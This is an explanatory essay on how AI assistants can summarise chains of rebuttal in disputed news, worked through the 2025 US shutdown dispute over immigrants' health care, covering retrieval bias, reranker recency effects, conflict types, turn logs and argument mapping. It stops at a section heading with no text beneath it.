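# How AI summaries should handle chains of rebuttal on contested current events

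## What a chain of rebuttals is and what a summary can do with it

A chain of rebuttals is a series of statements in a dispute in which each speaker answers the one before. In political disputes, one party often makes an accusation, the other denies it, the accusers produce a document, and the accused reply that the document means something else. People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini about these disputes, sometimes while they are still going on. A short answer has to leave out most of the exchange, and it can change what the reader believes through which statements it keeps, how it orders them, and whether it adds a judgement.

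### A dispute in five turns

The US federal government shut down on October 1, 2025, after Congress failed to agree on a funding bill. Republicans wanted to extend spending at current levels. Democrats, whose votes they needed, had proposed a bill that would also have extended expiring subsidies for private health insurance and repealed health care cuts that President Trump had signed into law in July. Republicans first called the July law the One Big Beautiful Bill Act and later the Working Families Tax Cut. It set new limits on which immigrants could use federal health programmes. The dispute over those limits continued throughout the six-week shutdown, and its main line has five turns, T1 to T5.

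T1 is the accusation. On September 22 the Senate Republicans' account on X listed free health care for "illegal aliens" among the Democrats' demands, according to the fact-checking site FactCheck.org in *Lawmakers’ Health Care, Government Shutdown Claims* (2025). Vice President JD Vance expanded on the charge on Fox News on September 28, saying Democrats were threatening a shutdown because they wanted to give "hundreds of billions of dollars of health care benefits to illegal aliens." The quotation appears at the top of KFF Health News' *GOP Falsely Ties Shutdown to Democrats’ Alleged Drive To Give All* (2025), a joint fact check with PolitiFact.

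T2 is the denial. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called the charge "an outright lie" on September 30. He gave his reason the next morning in an interview, which his office published as *Leader Jeffries on Good Morning America* (2025). He said that federal law forbids insuring undocumented immigrants through Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), Medicare (for the elderly and some disabled people), the children's programme or the Affordable Care Act (subsidised private insurance). He added that Democrats were not trying to change that. He was right about the law, and even the conservative Washington Examiner's *Fact check* agreed that the major programmes cannot enrol people who lack any authorisation to be in the country.

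For T3, Republicans turned from existing law to the Democrats' bill. "Look at page 57. Section 2141," House Speaker Mike Johnson told an interviewer on October 1, according to the Office of Speaker Johnson (2025). The bill's text on the U.S. Congress website shows that Section 2141 repeals the July law's health subtitle and orders that existing law apply as if that subtitle had never passed. The White House's *Democrat Plan to Fund Healthcare for Illegal Immigrants* (2025) put the ten-year cost of the relevant repeals at $193 billion. It attributed nearly half of that, $91.4 billion, to insurance subsidies for non-citizens and $28.2 billion to emergency Medicaid, which reimburses hospitals for emergency treatment of people who would qualify for Medicaid except for their immigration status. Another $34.6 billion came from what the White House called the California loophole, a way for states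 to draw federal matching money and spend it on illegal immigrants' coverage.

T4 concerns who those provisions affect. The fullest version is *Rolling Back the Big Beautiful Bill’s Health Care Provisions*, published on October 2, 2025 by the health policy research organisation KFF. The July law's eligibility limits affect only people who are lawfully present, such as refugees, people with asylum and survivors of trafficking, because undocumented immigrants were already ineligible. Hospitals must stabilise anyone who arrives needing emergency care, and Medicaid must pay them for it. The July law lowered the federal share of that payment in some states but left both duties in place. The non-partisan Congressional Budget Office's *Clarifications of Marketplace Coverage and Eligibility Under Public Law 119-21* (2025), a letter to three Republican committee chairmen, supports KFF on the largest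 item in the White House's table, since it confirms that applicants for the insurance subsidy must be lawfully present. Much of T4 came from analysts and fact-checkers. Some Democratic politicians then borrowed it, as in the Office of Rep. Bobby Scott's *Correcting Record on Immigrants and Health Care*, which quotes PolitiFact and CNN, while others just repeated T2.

T5 is an objection to the word "lawfully". Vance said on October 1 that the Biden administration had given "mass parole" to millions of illegal aliens and then made them eligible for benefits. (Parole is permission to stay temporarily for urgent humanitarian reasons or a significant public benefit.) The next day, Johnson referred to people "improperly granted asylum and parole", in the Office of Speaker Johnson's *House Republican Leadership Press Conference Day Two of the Democrat-Led Government Shutdown* (2025). Jason Richwine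 of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours low immigration, makes the best argument for this position in the Washington Examiner's *Widespread ‘fact-checker’ failure on public health benefits for illegal immigrants*. He points out that "illegal immigrant" has no formal definition in law. The Department of Homeland Security, the Pew Research Center and the Migration Policy Institute all count parolees, and people with Temporary Protected Status, in their estimates of the unauthorised population. Richwine argues that Republicans may therefore do the same.

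That is a serious argument, but it covers only some of the people concerned. The July law also shut out refugees and trafficking victims, and Julia Gelatt of the Migration Policy Institute told FactCheck.org that most people would consider those groups legal immigrants. She also called "lawfully present" a politically contested category, which supports Richwine's argument. PolitiFact and KFF Health News also replied to Vance, in effect adding a sixth turn to the chain. They said that people with Temporary Protected Status cannot get Medicaid at all and that many parolees must wait five years for it. Their reply leaves out the insurance subsidies, which both groups could get.

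The numbers T1 to T5 follow the logic of the exchange, which only roughly matches the order of the dates. Vance made the emergency-care point of T3 and the parole point of T5 in a single interview, a day before KFF published its version of T4. On September 28, two days before Jeffries called the charge a lie, Johnson conceded that existing law barred such spending and added that Democrats were demanding to change it. Experienced politicians answer objections before anyone raises them, so sorting statements by date does not reliably show who is answering whom.

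### Turns, trees and two kinds of reply

A turn is one dated statement by an identifiable speaker, such as Johnson's remark about page 57. A statement attributed only to "Republicans" counts as a turn once someone supplies the speaker's name and the date.

T1 to T5 form a single chain only because they leave out the side branches. The full exchange is an argument tree, which consists of a claim, all the replies to it, the replies to those replies, and so on. It branches wherever a turn has more than one reply. T3 contained separate points about eligibility and emergency care, and each drew its own reply. The argument about emergency care continued after T4 without addressing parole. Johnson posted on October 5 that Democrats wanted hospitals "paid MORE to treat illegal aliens than American citizens", and PolitiFact (2025) checked that claim separately.

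Another branch starts at T1, which claims both that the Democrats' bill would pay for illegal immigrants' health care and that this was why they let the government close. T2 to T5 are almost entirely about what the bill would pay for. On motive, the Democrats' own fact sheet, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Resolution to Prevent Republican Shutdown* (2025), presented the bill as a reversal of health care cuts for 15 million Americans and an extension of the insurance subsidies. The Congressional Budget Office expects the July law to leave 10 million more people uninsured by 2034, of whom 1.4 million are lawfully present immigrants who lose eligibility. The Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *As Government Shutdown Looks Likely to End, Some Final Fact Checking* (2025) therefore calls restoring immigrants' coverage a secondary effect of the Democrats'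 proposal. The 1.4 million figure does not appear anywhere in T1 to T5.

A turn's depth is how many replies it is from the claim that began the dispute. T1 has depth 0 and T5 has depth 4.

Replies also differ in what they attack. In a rebutting reply, the speaker argues that the conclusion is false. In an undercutting reply, the speaker argues that the reason given does not support the conclusion, and may accept that the reason is true. Johnson's concession is a clear example of undercutting. Johnson accepts that the law forbids this spending but argues that this proves nothing about a bill that would change the law. People usually call both kinds of reply rebuttals, and the phrase "chain of rebuttals" covers both. In the shutdown dispute, only T2 is mainly a rebutting reply.

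| Turn | Gist | Depth | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | Democrats shut the government to fund health care for illegal immigrants | 0 | Opens the dispute |
| T2 | Federal law already bars undocumented immigrants from the main programmes | 1 | Rebuts T1 |
| T3 | The Democrats' bill would undo new limits on immigrants' eligibility and raise federal payments for emergency care | 2 | Undercuts T2 |
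| T4 | Those limits fall on people lawfully present, and the emergency money pays hospitals for care they must give | 3 | Undercuts T3 |
| T5 | Many of these people got their status improperly and should count as illegal | 4 | Undercuts T4 |

The run of undercutting replies matters for anyone summarising because, by T5, the two sides agree on what existing law forbids and what section 2141 repeals, and that parolees held a status the Biden administration gave them. Their remaining disagreement is mostly over what to call those people.

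### Where the account stops

If an assistant ends its account at T2, the Republican charge looks entirely made up, because the reader never learns that section 2141 exists.

If a summary ends at T3, the Democrats seem to have been hiding something. The reader sees a page number, a section number and a price of $193 billion. With no other information, they would probably assume the whole sum is for people in the country illegally, although the White House's own table describes much of it as spending on "non-citizens".

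An account that ends at T4 supports PolitiFact's verdict of "False" on Vance's statement. That is a good place to stop for someone who wants to know whether the bill would have enrolled people with no legal status in Medicaid, since the answer is no. But it makes the Republicans look as though they had misread the rules and had no further argument, when Vance had already made one.

If a summary includes T5, the dispute becomes one about definitions, which is how the Washington Examiner's news report presented it. But if the summary ends with T5 and doesn't comment on it, an argument about parolees will appear to cover refugees and trafficking survivors too.

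Republicans spoke at T1, T3 and T5. Democrats, or analysts who agreed with them, spoke at T2 and T4, so each additional turn shifts the advantage to the other side. An assistant could write all four accounts without including a false sentence.

### Three policies

Under a last-rebuttal policy, the summary ends with the newest reply or bases its conclusion on it. The case for it is that someone who has answered a criticism deserves to have the answer reported. If Vance has publicly responded to analysts' point, a summary that says they have refuted him misstates where the argument stands. The newest reply is also where a concession or new evidence would appear.

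A fixed-depth policy includes replies down to a set depth, whatever the subject and whoever is speaking. Its main advantage is that nobody can gain space by talking more. Johnson was still citing page 57 on October 14, in the Office of Speaker Johnson's *Speaker Johnson on Day 14 of the Democrat Shutdown* (2025). Senator Sheldon Whitehouse had restated T2 on October 3, after Republicans had answered it, in the Office of Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse's *Whitehouse Knocks Down Vice President’s Lies About Republican-caused Health Care Crisis* (2025). Under a depth limit, neither man would get more space for repeating his point. An outsider can also check whether an assistant followed the limit much more easily than they could check a rule that requires judgement. But somebody has to choose the limit, and in this dispute a limit of two replies ends on the Republicans' point, while a limit of three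 ends on the Democrats'.

A whole-tree policy includes every branch. The assistant doesn't have to decide which arguments to keep, a decision that either party could reasonably distrust. The reader can also see which points nobody has answered, and this is the only one of these policies certain to include the question of motive. But it makes summaries long. Even the five turns here, which are heavily simplified, took several hundred words to state with their evidence.

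### Who reads these answers, and what they need

YouGov, a polling firm, questioned almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the 2026 survey by the Reuters Institute (2026), a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford. Ten per cent use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. The growth came largely from Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) reported that use was not rising in Britain or the United States.

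Only a minority of people still use chatbots for news, but use is higher at the political extremes, at 16% among people who place themselves very far to the left and 15% among those very far to the right. Many of the people who ask an assistant about a shutdown will therefore have already chosen a side, and will notice if their side's answer is missing. Among those who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask whether a source is reliable.

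Only 4% of respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original reporting, compared with 19% from a search engine. This comparison overstates the gap, because only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news. Among those users, under half click through regularly. For many of the rest of these users, the summary may be the only account of the dispute they read.

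A summary for such readers has to meet four standards. It has to be accurate about the facts as well as the quotations. Vance said that his party had "turned off" federal money for emergency care, but Semafor's *GOP says Dems support health care for ‘illegal aliens’* (2025) reported that the law only trimmed it. A summary that quotes him without the correction repeats his error. The summary also has to be fair, which means giving each side the argument that its ablest defenders would choose. For the Republicans that is Richwine's point about definitions. For the Democrats it is KFF's account of who loses coverage, which supports their case better than another accusation of lying. Finally, the summary has to be brief, because people come to chatbots partly to save time; 39% of users say AI is faster than other ways of getting news.

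The remaining standard is currency, which can conflict with accuracy. On October 2 the newest statements, Johnson's itemised costs and KFF's explanation of the rules, were also among the most detailed. But on October 19 Trump told Fox News that Democrats wanted $1.5 trillion for illegal aliens' health care. FactCheck.org pointed out in *Trump Falsely Claims Democrats Want $1.5 Trillion for ‘Illegal Aliens’* that this was the ten-year cost of their entire bill. It was also nearly eight times the White House's own figure for all non-citizens. A summary written that evening would have been wrong if it had accepted his claim because it was the latest.

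## Collecting every turn and keeping the account current

An assistant has to find the turns in a dispute before it can decide how much of the dispute to report. An assistant with web search usually works in four steps. It turns the user's question into search queries, and a search engine retrieves pages that match them. A model called a reranker then sorts those pages, or passages cut from them, by how relevant they look. The assistant writes its answer from the passages near the top. If a turn is lost at any step, it will be missing from the answer, and the reader probably won't know.

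### Queries and snippets

The wording of a query can favour one side. A search for "health care for illegal aliens" uses the Republicans' phrase, so it will match their pages better than KFF's, which refer to "lawfully present" immigrants. Filtering by date can also cause problems. *TimelyRAG* (2026), a paper on searching documents that change over time, tested a filter that discards any page whose dates don't fit. The search scored lower with the filter than without it. On October 14, 2025, a filter for the past week would have kept Johnson's latest repetition of the page 57 argument and dropped KFF's explanation from October 2.

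Search engines also return short snippets, which can make compatible sources seem to disagree. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) searched Google for when Toyota "first came" and got snippets with dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history. Cost figures in the shutdown dispute also seem to conflict. The White House put the cost of the Democrats' repeals at $193 billion, while PolitiFact (2025) cited a KFF figure of $131 billion. The table in the White House memo explains most of the gap. Its four lines on eligibility and insurance subsidies add up to $130 billion, close to KFF's figure for the provisions on legal immigrants. The other $63 billion is for emergency care and the California loophole. An assistant has to open both documents to see this.

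### What a date does to the ranking

*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a date alone can move a passage up the ranking. It used seven models from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a small and a large version each of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

In the listwise test, each model sorted 100 passages for each of 129 search questions. The researchers then put an invented publication date in front of every passage, left the text unchanged, and had the model sort the list again. The first passage got January 1, 1926, the next got 1927, and so on up to 2025 for the last. Sorting by date alone, newest first, would have reversed the list.

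No model came close to that, but all seven moved newer-dated passages into the top ten. Passages moved an average of 1.8 places (GPT-4o) to 5.3 places (the small Llama), and GPT-3.5 Turbo moved one passage 95 places. The average date in the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, which is a smaller change than it sounds. Neighbouring passages were a year apart, so a single passage jumping from 58th place to tenth would shift the average by 4.8 years. The top ten also began with the oldest dates on the list, so any passage moved into it would have made the average newer. The researchers report no second sort without dates for comparison.

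The pairwise test is easier to interpret. The two Llamas and the two Qwens chose the more relevant of two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. The small Llama reversed its choice in 25% of pairs on average, the large Llama in 21%, the small Qwen in 12% and the large Qwen in 9%. Some of those reversals may have come from adding any label at all, which the researchers didn't check by giving the preferred passage the newer date. Still, equally relevant passages are common in news, where several pages describe the same press conference. The test can't show whether a gap of a few hours or days, as in the shutdown dispute, would have the same effect as a gap of 45 years.

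Nobody appears to have repeated the reranking test on the leading models of 2026. The nearest evidence concerns the writing step. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page, each labelled with the date of its last edit and the date it had supposedly been collected. Swapping two collection dates that were one day apart cut correct answers by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open-weight models, although the text and the edit dates stayed the same. Telling the models to ignore collection dates barely helped. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects on the Wikipedia pages. The best current models are therefore probably much harder to mislead with date labels than the ones Fang and colleagues tested, but a search service may well use a smaller, cheaper model for reranking.

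Rerankers can also make the opposite mistake. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 rerankers on questions about current facts, such as who coaches a football team. Each question came with one up-to-date passage and 50 wrong ones. The rerankers often ranked older, more detailed passages higher, and at least 84% of the wrong passages they placed above the right one were out of date. A method that adds a bonus for recency raised one score on changing facts from 62 to 78 but cut the score on stable facts from 61 to 40. A reader following a political dispute needs both kinds of fact, such as the current state of the law and the text of a bill from September 2025, so a single recency setting for the whole search is likely to get one of them wrong.

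### When a newer source replaces an older one

A newer source may disagree with an older one because the facts have changed, someone has corrected an error, or a party to the dispute has replied. A reply, unlike a change or a correction, does not make the older source out of date.

The facts in the shutdown dispute have changed since October 2025, when PolitiFact wrote that some legal immigrants "will lose" access to Medicaid. The limits took effect on October 1, 2026, according to NPR's *As of Oct. 1, refugees lose access to Medicaid across the country* (Simmons-Duffin, 2026). The Associated Press article *Trump's Medicaid cuts strip refugees and other legal immigrants* (Schuettler and Hussein, 2026) reports that the estimated number who lost coverage is in the hundreds of thousands. "Will lose" is now wrong for Medicaid, but it is still right for some of the immigrants with subsidised private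 insurance, because the limits there start on January 1, 2027.

A correction applies to a claim that was wrong from the start, such as Vance's remark that the July law had "turned off" the emergency-care money. Even the Heritage Foundation's *Yes, Senate Democrats Have Shut Down the Government* (2025), which takes the Republican side, says the law cut the federal share in some states from 90% to the state's standard rate. An assistant should give the correct figure for the law and keep Vance's remark as a record of what he said.

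T5 is only a reply. Vance's point about parole came after Jeffries' denial, but it did not change the law that Jeffries had described. Politicians tend to present their replies as corrections, but an assistant can check whether the original source has changed its text or whether a document settles the point. In October 2025, for example, Trump's $1.5 trillion was the newest figure from the White House. When FactCheck.org asked for evidence, a spokeswoman first sent the older memo with the $193 billion total, according to *Trump Falsely Claims Democrats Want $1.5 Trillion for ‘Illegal Aliens’*. She then said that Trump was right, though no new calculation supported his number.

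Cattan and colleagues use a longer list of conflicts and propose a response to each. The shutdown dispute has an example of every kind:

| What the sources show | Response called for | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No conflict | Answer directly | Section 2141 would repeal the July law's health provisions |
| Complementary information | Combine the answers | $193 billion and $131 billion count different provisions |
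| Conflicting opinions or research | Describe the debate neutrally | Whether parolees count as illegal immigrants |
| Outdated information | Prefer the newer source | Refugees "will lose" Medicaid |
| Misinformation | Disregard the false source | $1.5 trillion for illegal immigrants' health care |

Researchers tested models on 458 questions, each with about nine search results. With an ordinary prompt, the models gave the right kind of response to between 59% and 68% of the questions. Questions with conflicting opinions were by far the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its thinking mode, handled only 36% of those correctly, and the errors the researchers examined gave one viewpoint or leaned heavily towards it. Its score rose to 73% when the researchers had it name the kind of conflict before answering, and to 88% when they gave it the correct label. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and another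 AI model graded the answers, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the gain from identifying the conflict first.

Two changes would make the scheme fit politics better. First, an assistant should label each disputed point instead of the whole question, because one question about the shutdown raises all five kinds of conflict. Second, it should correct misinformation the user may have heard instead of disregarding it, as the scheme now requires. Leaving out a wrong date works for a television premiere, but a user who has just heard the President say $1.5 trillion needs to see that number and learn what is wrong with it.

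### Keeping a log of turns

To apply these distinctions, an assistant needs to log each turn's speaker, date and first-hand source, along with the turn it answers. A first-hand source is the transcript, bill, post or memo itself, not a news report about it. For T5, The Western Journal, a partisan conservative site, has the longest quotation from Vance, and PolitiFact has a shorter one from a briefing. Both are useful mainly for finding the recordings.

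A log may need times as well as dates to put turns in order. Jeffries gave his reason for T2 on breakfast television on October 1. Vance entered the White House briefing room at 1:19 that afternoon, according to the White House press pool (2025), and defended his claim there with the argument about immigration status.

Each turn should have its own entry, even when several appear in one document. The White House memo lists the costs that belong to T3 and includes a complaint about the Biden administration's "misuse of the parole and asylum processes", which belongs to T5. A turn can also have several versions. Johnson made the T1 accusation on CNN on September 28 (The Washington Times, 2025), and the interviewer put Johnson's accusation to Jeffries on October 1.

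| Turn | Speaker and date | First-hand source | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | Senate Republicans' X account, September 22; Vance and Johnson, September 28 | The post; Fox News and CNN interviews | Opens the dispute |
| T2 | Jeffries, September 30 and the morning of October 1 | Transcript from the Office of Leader Jeffries for October 1 | T1 |
| T3 | Johnson, October 1, with costs on October 2 | Section 2141 of the bill; White House memo; transcript from the Office of Speaker Johnson | T2 |
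| T4 | PolitiFact, October 1; KFF, October 2 | Their own articles | T3 |
| T5 | Vance, October 1; Johnson, October 2 | Recordings of Vance's interview and briefing; transcript from the Office of Speaker Johnson | The argument in T4, which critics were already making on October 1 |

The entry for T5 depends on finding early versions of T4. On October 1, the CNN host Jake Tapper told Jeffries that the bill's provisions covered people who were "noncitizens" but "not illegal", according to Fox News' *CNN host presses Hakeem Jeffries on Medicaid funding for 'noncitizens'* (2025). If the log contained only KFF's version of T4, T5 would seem to answer an argument nobody had made yet.

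### Looking for the reply

After logging a turn, the assistant should search for the other side's reply by name, such as "Jeffries emergency Medicaid". That search leads to the same CNN interview, in which Jeffries dismissed the emergency-care point as a matter of state law. This was a poor answer because the dispute was about the federal share of the bill. Senator Ruben Gallego gave a better answer, quoted in the Washington Examiner, that Republicans had not cut immigrants' access to emergency rooms. An assistant that stopped at the party leader's reply would have presented a weak version of the Democrats' case.

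A summary should count copies of a reply only once. Schuster (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open-weight models preferred information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals and social media, but that repeating a claim from the less credible sources could reverse the preference. Duplicates are easy to collect by accident. For example, Fortune's *Trump's Medicaid cuts strip health coverage from some legal immigrants* (2026) is the Associated Press story by Schuettler and Hussein under a slightly different headline.

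When the search finds no reply, the log should record exactly what is known. "Declined to comment" means that someone asked and the speaker refused. "Did not respond" means that someone asked and got no answer. "No reply found" means only that the search didn't find one. PolitiFact reported that the White House had not responded to its request for comment, but the same article describes a White House account on X defending the claim with screenshots of the bill. Summarising this as "the White House offered no defence" would have been false.

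Models can also read too much into a gap in a record. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked AI judges to spot answers that cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. Given the text of both documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such errors. When the researchers added a record that was missing those replacements, Gemini caught only one, and GPT-5.5's catches fell from 23 to nine. Changing the record's wording to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for both models, though it also brought back some false alarms. A log of turns should carry a similar warning, such as "No reply found in a search on October 2; there may be one."

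### Dating the answer and updating it

The finished answer should give the date of the search and the date of the newest turn it includes. A reader who sees "searched October 20, newest statement October 19" knows what the answer could have covered. But the search date should stay out of the passages that the model reads. Oh and colleagues found that adding a real collection date made three of the five open-weight models they tested less accurate. Ordinary software can add the search date after the model has written the answer.

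An answer needs updating when a law or court ruling takes effect, when a source it relies on issues a correction, when a speaker concedes a point, or when someone answers an argument that the log lists as unanswered. The dates of some of these events are known well ahead. Anyone who read the July law in 2025 could have scheduled checks for October 1, 2026 and January 1, 2027.

The account doesn't need rewriting when someone repeats a claim. Johnson went through page 57 again in *Republicans are being responsible* (2025), which his office published on October 3, so T3 needs only a new date beside it. Trump's $1.5 trillion figure was a new claim, so it needed its own entry and a search for replies.

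The October 2026 coverage also contains a new turn. Asked about the people who had just lost Medicaid, the White House spokeswoman Lauren Bis said that immigrants "must be able to support themselves" without taking from benefits paid for by American taxpayers. In the statement that Schuettler and Hussein quote, she does not call those people illegal. The log should include this as a different argument for the same policy. It doesn't withdraw T5, so an assistant should not report it as a concession.

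## Mapping who answers whom

A log can record that Johnson answered Jeffries, but not which part of Jeffries' statement he answered. Argument mapping adds that detail. The person or model drawing the map puts each statement in its own box, links it to the exact statement it bears on, and labels the link.

### Where the method comes from

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts of an argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). A speaker makes a claim and supports it with data, or facts. A warrant is the rule that connects the data to the claim, and backing is the evidence for that rule. An argument may also include a qualifier, such as "probably", and a rebuttal, which for Toulmin means an exception to the rule, not an opponent's reply.

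People often leave the warrant out. In T3, Johnson claims that the Democrats' bill would fund illegal immigrants' health care, and his data are the words of section 2141. His unstated warrant is that the limits in the July law were keeping illegal immigrants out of federal programmes. KFF's reply in T4 disputes that warrant but not the data. A summary that quotes Johnson and then KFF without stating the warrant may leave readers wondering why KFF never disputes what section 2141 does.

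The American philosopher John Pollock drew the distinction between rebutting and undercutting. In his standard example, an object looks red, so someone concludes it is red. A trustworthy witness who says the object is white rebuts that conclusion. Someone who points out that a red light is shining on the object undercuts the reasoning, because the object may still be red, but its appearance no longer shows that it is.

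A speaker can also deny the reason itself, which *AKReF* (2025), a scheme for representing arguments, calls undermining. Not everyone uses the terms the same way. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) cites Pollock, but its example of a rebuttal, "The lawn isn't wet at all", denies the reason for thinking it rained. A map avoids this confusion by giving each reason its own box, so a reply that denies a reason rebuts that box.

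Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems in 1970. Their maps begin with an issue, written as a question. Positions answer the question, and arguments support or oppose the positions. Starting from a question helps because two statements that seem to contradict each other may answer different questions.

Kialo, a public debate website that opened in 2017, offers a simpler version. Each debate has a thesis at the top with pros and cons below it, and users can add pros and cons to any of those. The trees are easy to read, but Kialo has only one kind of con, so KFF's point about lawfully present immigrants would get the same label as a denial that section 2141 exists.

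### Drawing the map

The mapper begins by writing down the question, and its wording can decide the answer. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Fact Checking Claims about Medicaid and Marketplace Health Coverage for Immigrants* (2025) considers whether the Democrats' proposals would increase coverage for "undocumented immigrants" and answers no. Fleisher (2025), in *Are Democrats Trying to Give Health Care to Illegal Aliens?*, concludes that the answer depends on what "illegal aliens" means. Both answers are reasonable. Parolees have documents from the government, so the word "undocumented" excludes them from the first question. A more neutral question would be which immigrants stood to gain from the proposals, and whether any of them were in the country illegally.

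The next step is to split compound claims. In September 2025, three Republican congressmen said the July law would end insurance subsidies for 1.2 million "illegal immigrants or non-citizens", according to *Lawmakers’ Health Care, Government Shutdown Claims*. Because of the "or", this could be true even if all 1.2 million were in the country legally. In one line, the White House's *FACT* (2025), a statement from October 1, claims that Democrats would restore Medicaid for people with asylum or parole and that the Biden administration granted those statuses "improperly". The first claim follows from the bill's text, but the second needs separate evidence.

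The White House memo behind the $193 billion figure also contains a complaint about fairness. It attributes $27.3 billion to a rule that gives insurance subsidies to some immigrants below the poverty line, although citizens with the same income can't get them. Someone could agree that this is unfair and still think every one of those immigrants is here legally, so the complaint needs its own box.

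The mapper then places each turn under the exact statement it answers. T2 contains two statements, one about existing law and one about the Democrats' proposals. A single label for T3 would hide that Johnson's argument about section 2141 answers them differently. Johnson accepts the statement about existing law but undercuts the conclusion Jeffries drew from it, and he rebuts the statement about the Democrats' proposals.

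Putting a short phrase in front of the reply helps identify its label. "That's false, because" fits a rebuttal, "Even so, that doesn't show" fits undercutting, and "Yes, and" fits support.

Merging repetitions keeps the map short, but small changes in wording can matter. On October 16, the House Ways and Means Committee's *Democrats' Failed Health Care Policies* (2025) repeated T1 and T3. Its version of T1 is about insurance subsidies, a narrower charge than "health care" that can be settled directly from the rules on subsidies. The map should keep the narrower wording beside the committee's name.

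The Democrats' denials differ more. Jeffries was talking about coverage, while Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called it a lie that any federal health care dollars go to illegal immigrants, according to the Washington Examiner. Emergency Medicaid is an obvious objection to Schumer's denial. The Congressional Budget Office put federal spending on it at $2.75 billion in 2023, though it couldn't separate illegal immigrants from legal ones who were still waiting to qualify for full Medicaid. Merging the two denials would either attribute Schumer's overstatement to Jeffries or hide it. Schumer's spokesperson gave FactCheck.org a more careful statement about insurance coverage, which can be grouped with Jeffries'.

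Finally, the mapper marks replies that change the subject. Senator Patty Murray said Republicans had to "resort to outright lies" to defend their health policies, The Spokesman-Review reported. That remark is about Republicans' motives and gives no reason to think T1 is false. Mitchell (2025), in *White House Memo Exposes Democrats’ History of Pushing Health Care*, reported another example, an October memo on the Biden administration's record that the White House gave to a conservative news site. That record can't show what a September 2025 bill would do.

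Senator Gallego's reply on emergency care needs to be split. The part about access to emergency rooms was an answer, but his statement that Republicans would cut the insurance of 4 million Americans was not. That statement is relevant to why Democrats refused to pass the Republican funding bill, so the mapper should move it to that question rather than delete it.

### The shutdown dispute as a map

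Applied to T1 to T5, these steps produce the map below. Each indented statement answers or supports the one it sits under.

- T1, Senate Republicans and Vance: the Democrats' bill would pay for illegal immigrants' health care.
  - T2, Jeffries, rebuts: federal law already bars undocumented immigrants from coverage.
    - T3, Johnson, undercuts: a bill can change the law, so existing law doesn't settle the matter.
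  - T2, Jeffries, rebuts: Democrats have proposed nothing that would change that law.
    - T3, Johnson, rebuts: section 2141 would repeal the July law's limits on immigrants' eligibility.
      - T4, KFF, undercuts: those limits affect only people who are lawfully present.
        - T5, Vance and Johnson, undercut: many of those people got their status improperly and count as illegal.
  - T3, White House, supports: the bill would raise federal payments for illegal immigrants' emergency care.
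    - T4, KFF, undercuts: the money pays hospitals for care they must give anyway.
  - T3, White House, supports: the bill would reopen the California loophole.

The other half of T1, that Democrats closed the government for this purpose, needs a map of its own.

The emergency-care argument sits directly under T1 because it supports T1 regardless of what Jeffries said. Its depth on the map is therefore 1, although all of T3 had a depth of 2 in the chain.

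Nothing in T1 to T5 answers the California argument, although the White House puts a higher cost on California's practice than on emergency care. The White House says nearly 80% of the savings come from ending that practice, but its source is the Medicaid agency's internal data, which outsiders can't check. One possible reply is that undocumented adults would no longer be able to enrol in California's programme from 2026, as Michigan Public's *GOP blames government shutdown on health care for undocumented people. That's false* (2025) reports. An assistant that had only the chain would have no reason to search for this reply.

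### Three questions that look like one

The map separates three questions that look like one in the two parties' chain of rebuttals: what the law allowed, what the bill would have changed, and who counts as an illegal immigrant.

The Medicaid eligibility rules are a matter of record. Fleisher explains that before the July law, refugees, people with asylum and people with at least a year's parole could qualify for full Medicaid. Section 71109 of that law limited full Medicaid, from October 2026, to citizens and US nationals, permanent residents, certain Cubans and Haitians, and people from three Pacific island countries that have a treaty with the United States.

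The bill's text from the U.S. Congress also shows that section 2141 would have restored the earlier rules. Even on a simple point like this, a map should cite the section rather than the page, because Johnson sent people to page 57, while Fleisher found the provision on page 56.

The emergency-care branch can also be answered with a document. CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicaid, confirms in its guidance that federal matching money for emergency treatment continues under the new eligibility limits.

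Who counts as an illegal immigrant depends partly on whether "illegal" describes how people entered the country or the status they hold now. Fleisher writes that none of the people who would regain Medicaid had entered without any lawful authority. A Venezuelan man described in the Washington Examiner is a counterexample. Officers caught him crossing the border illegally in 2022, and he then received parole. He was lawfully present under KFF's definition but an illegal immigrant under Vance's.

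Other parts of that question have factual or legal answers. A researcher at the Center for Immigration Studies testified to Congress that about 2.8 million people received parole under Biden. Federal law allows parole only case by case, and courts can decide whether the administration followed that rule. But no document can settle whether someone is an illegal immigrant if the government shouldn't have granted their status. An assistant that treated the whole dispute as one about definitions, as the Washington Examiner's report did, would withhold answers it could give about the law and the bill.

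### How well models recover the structure

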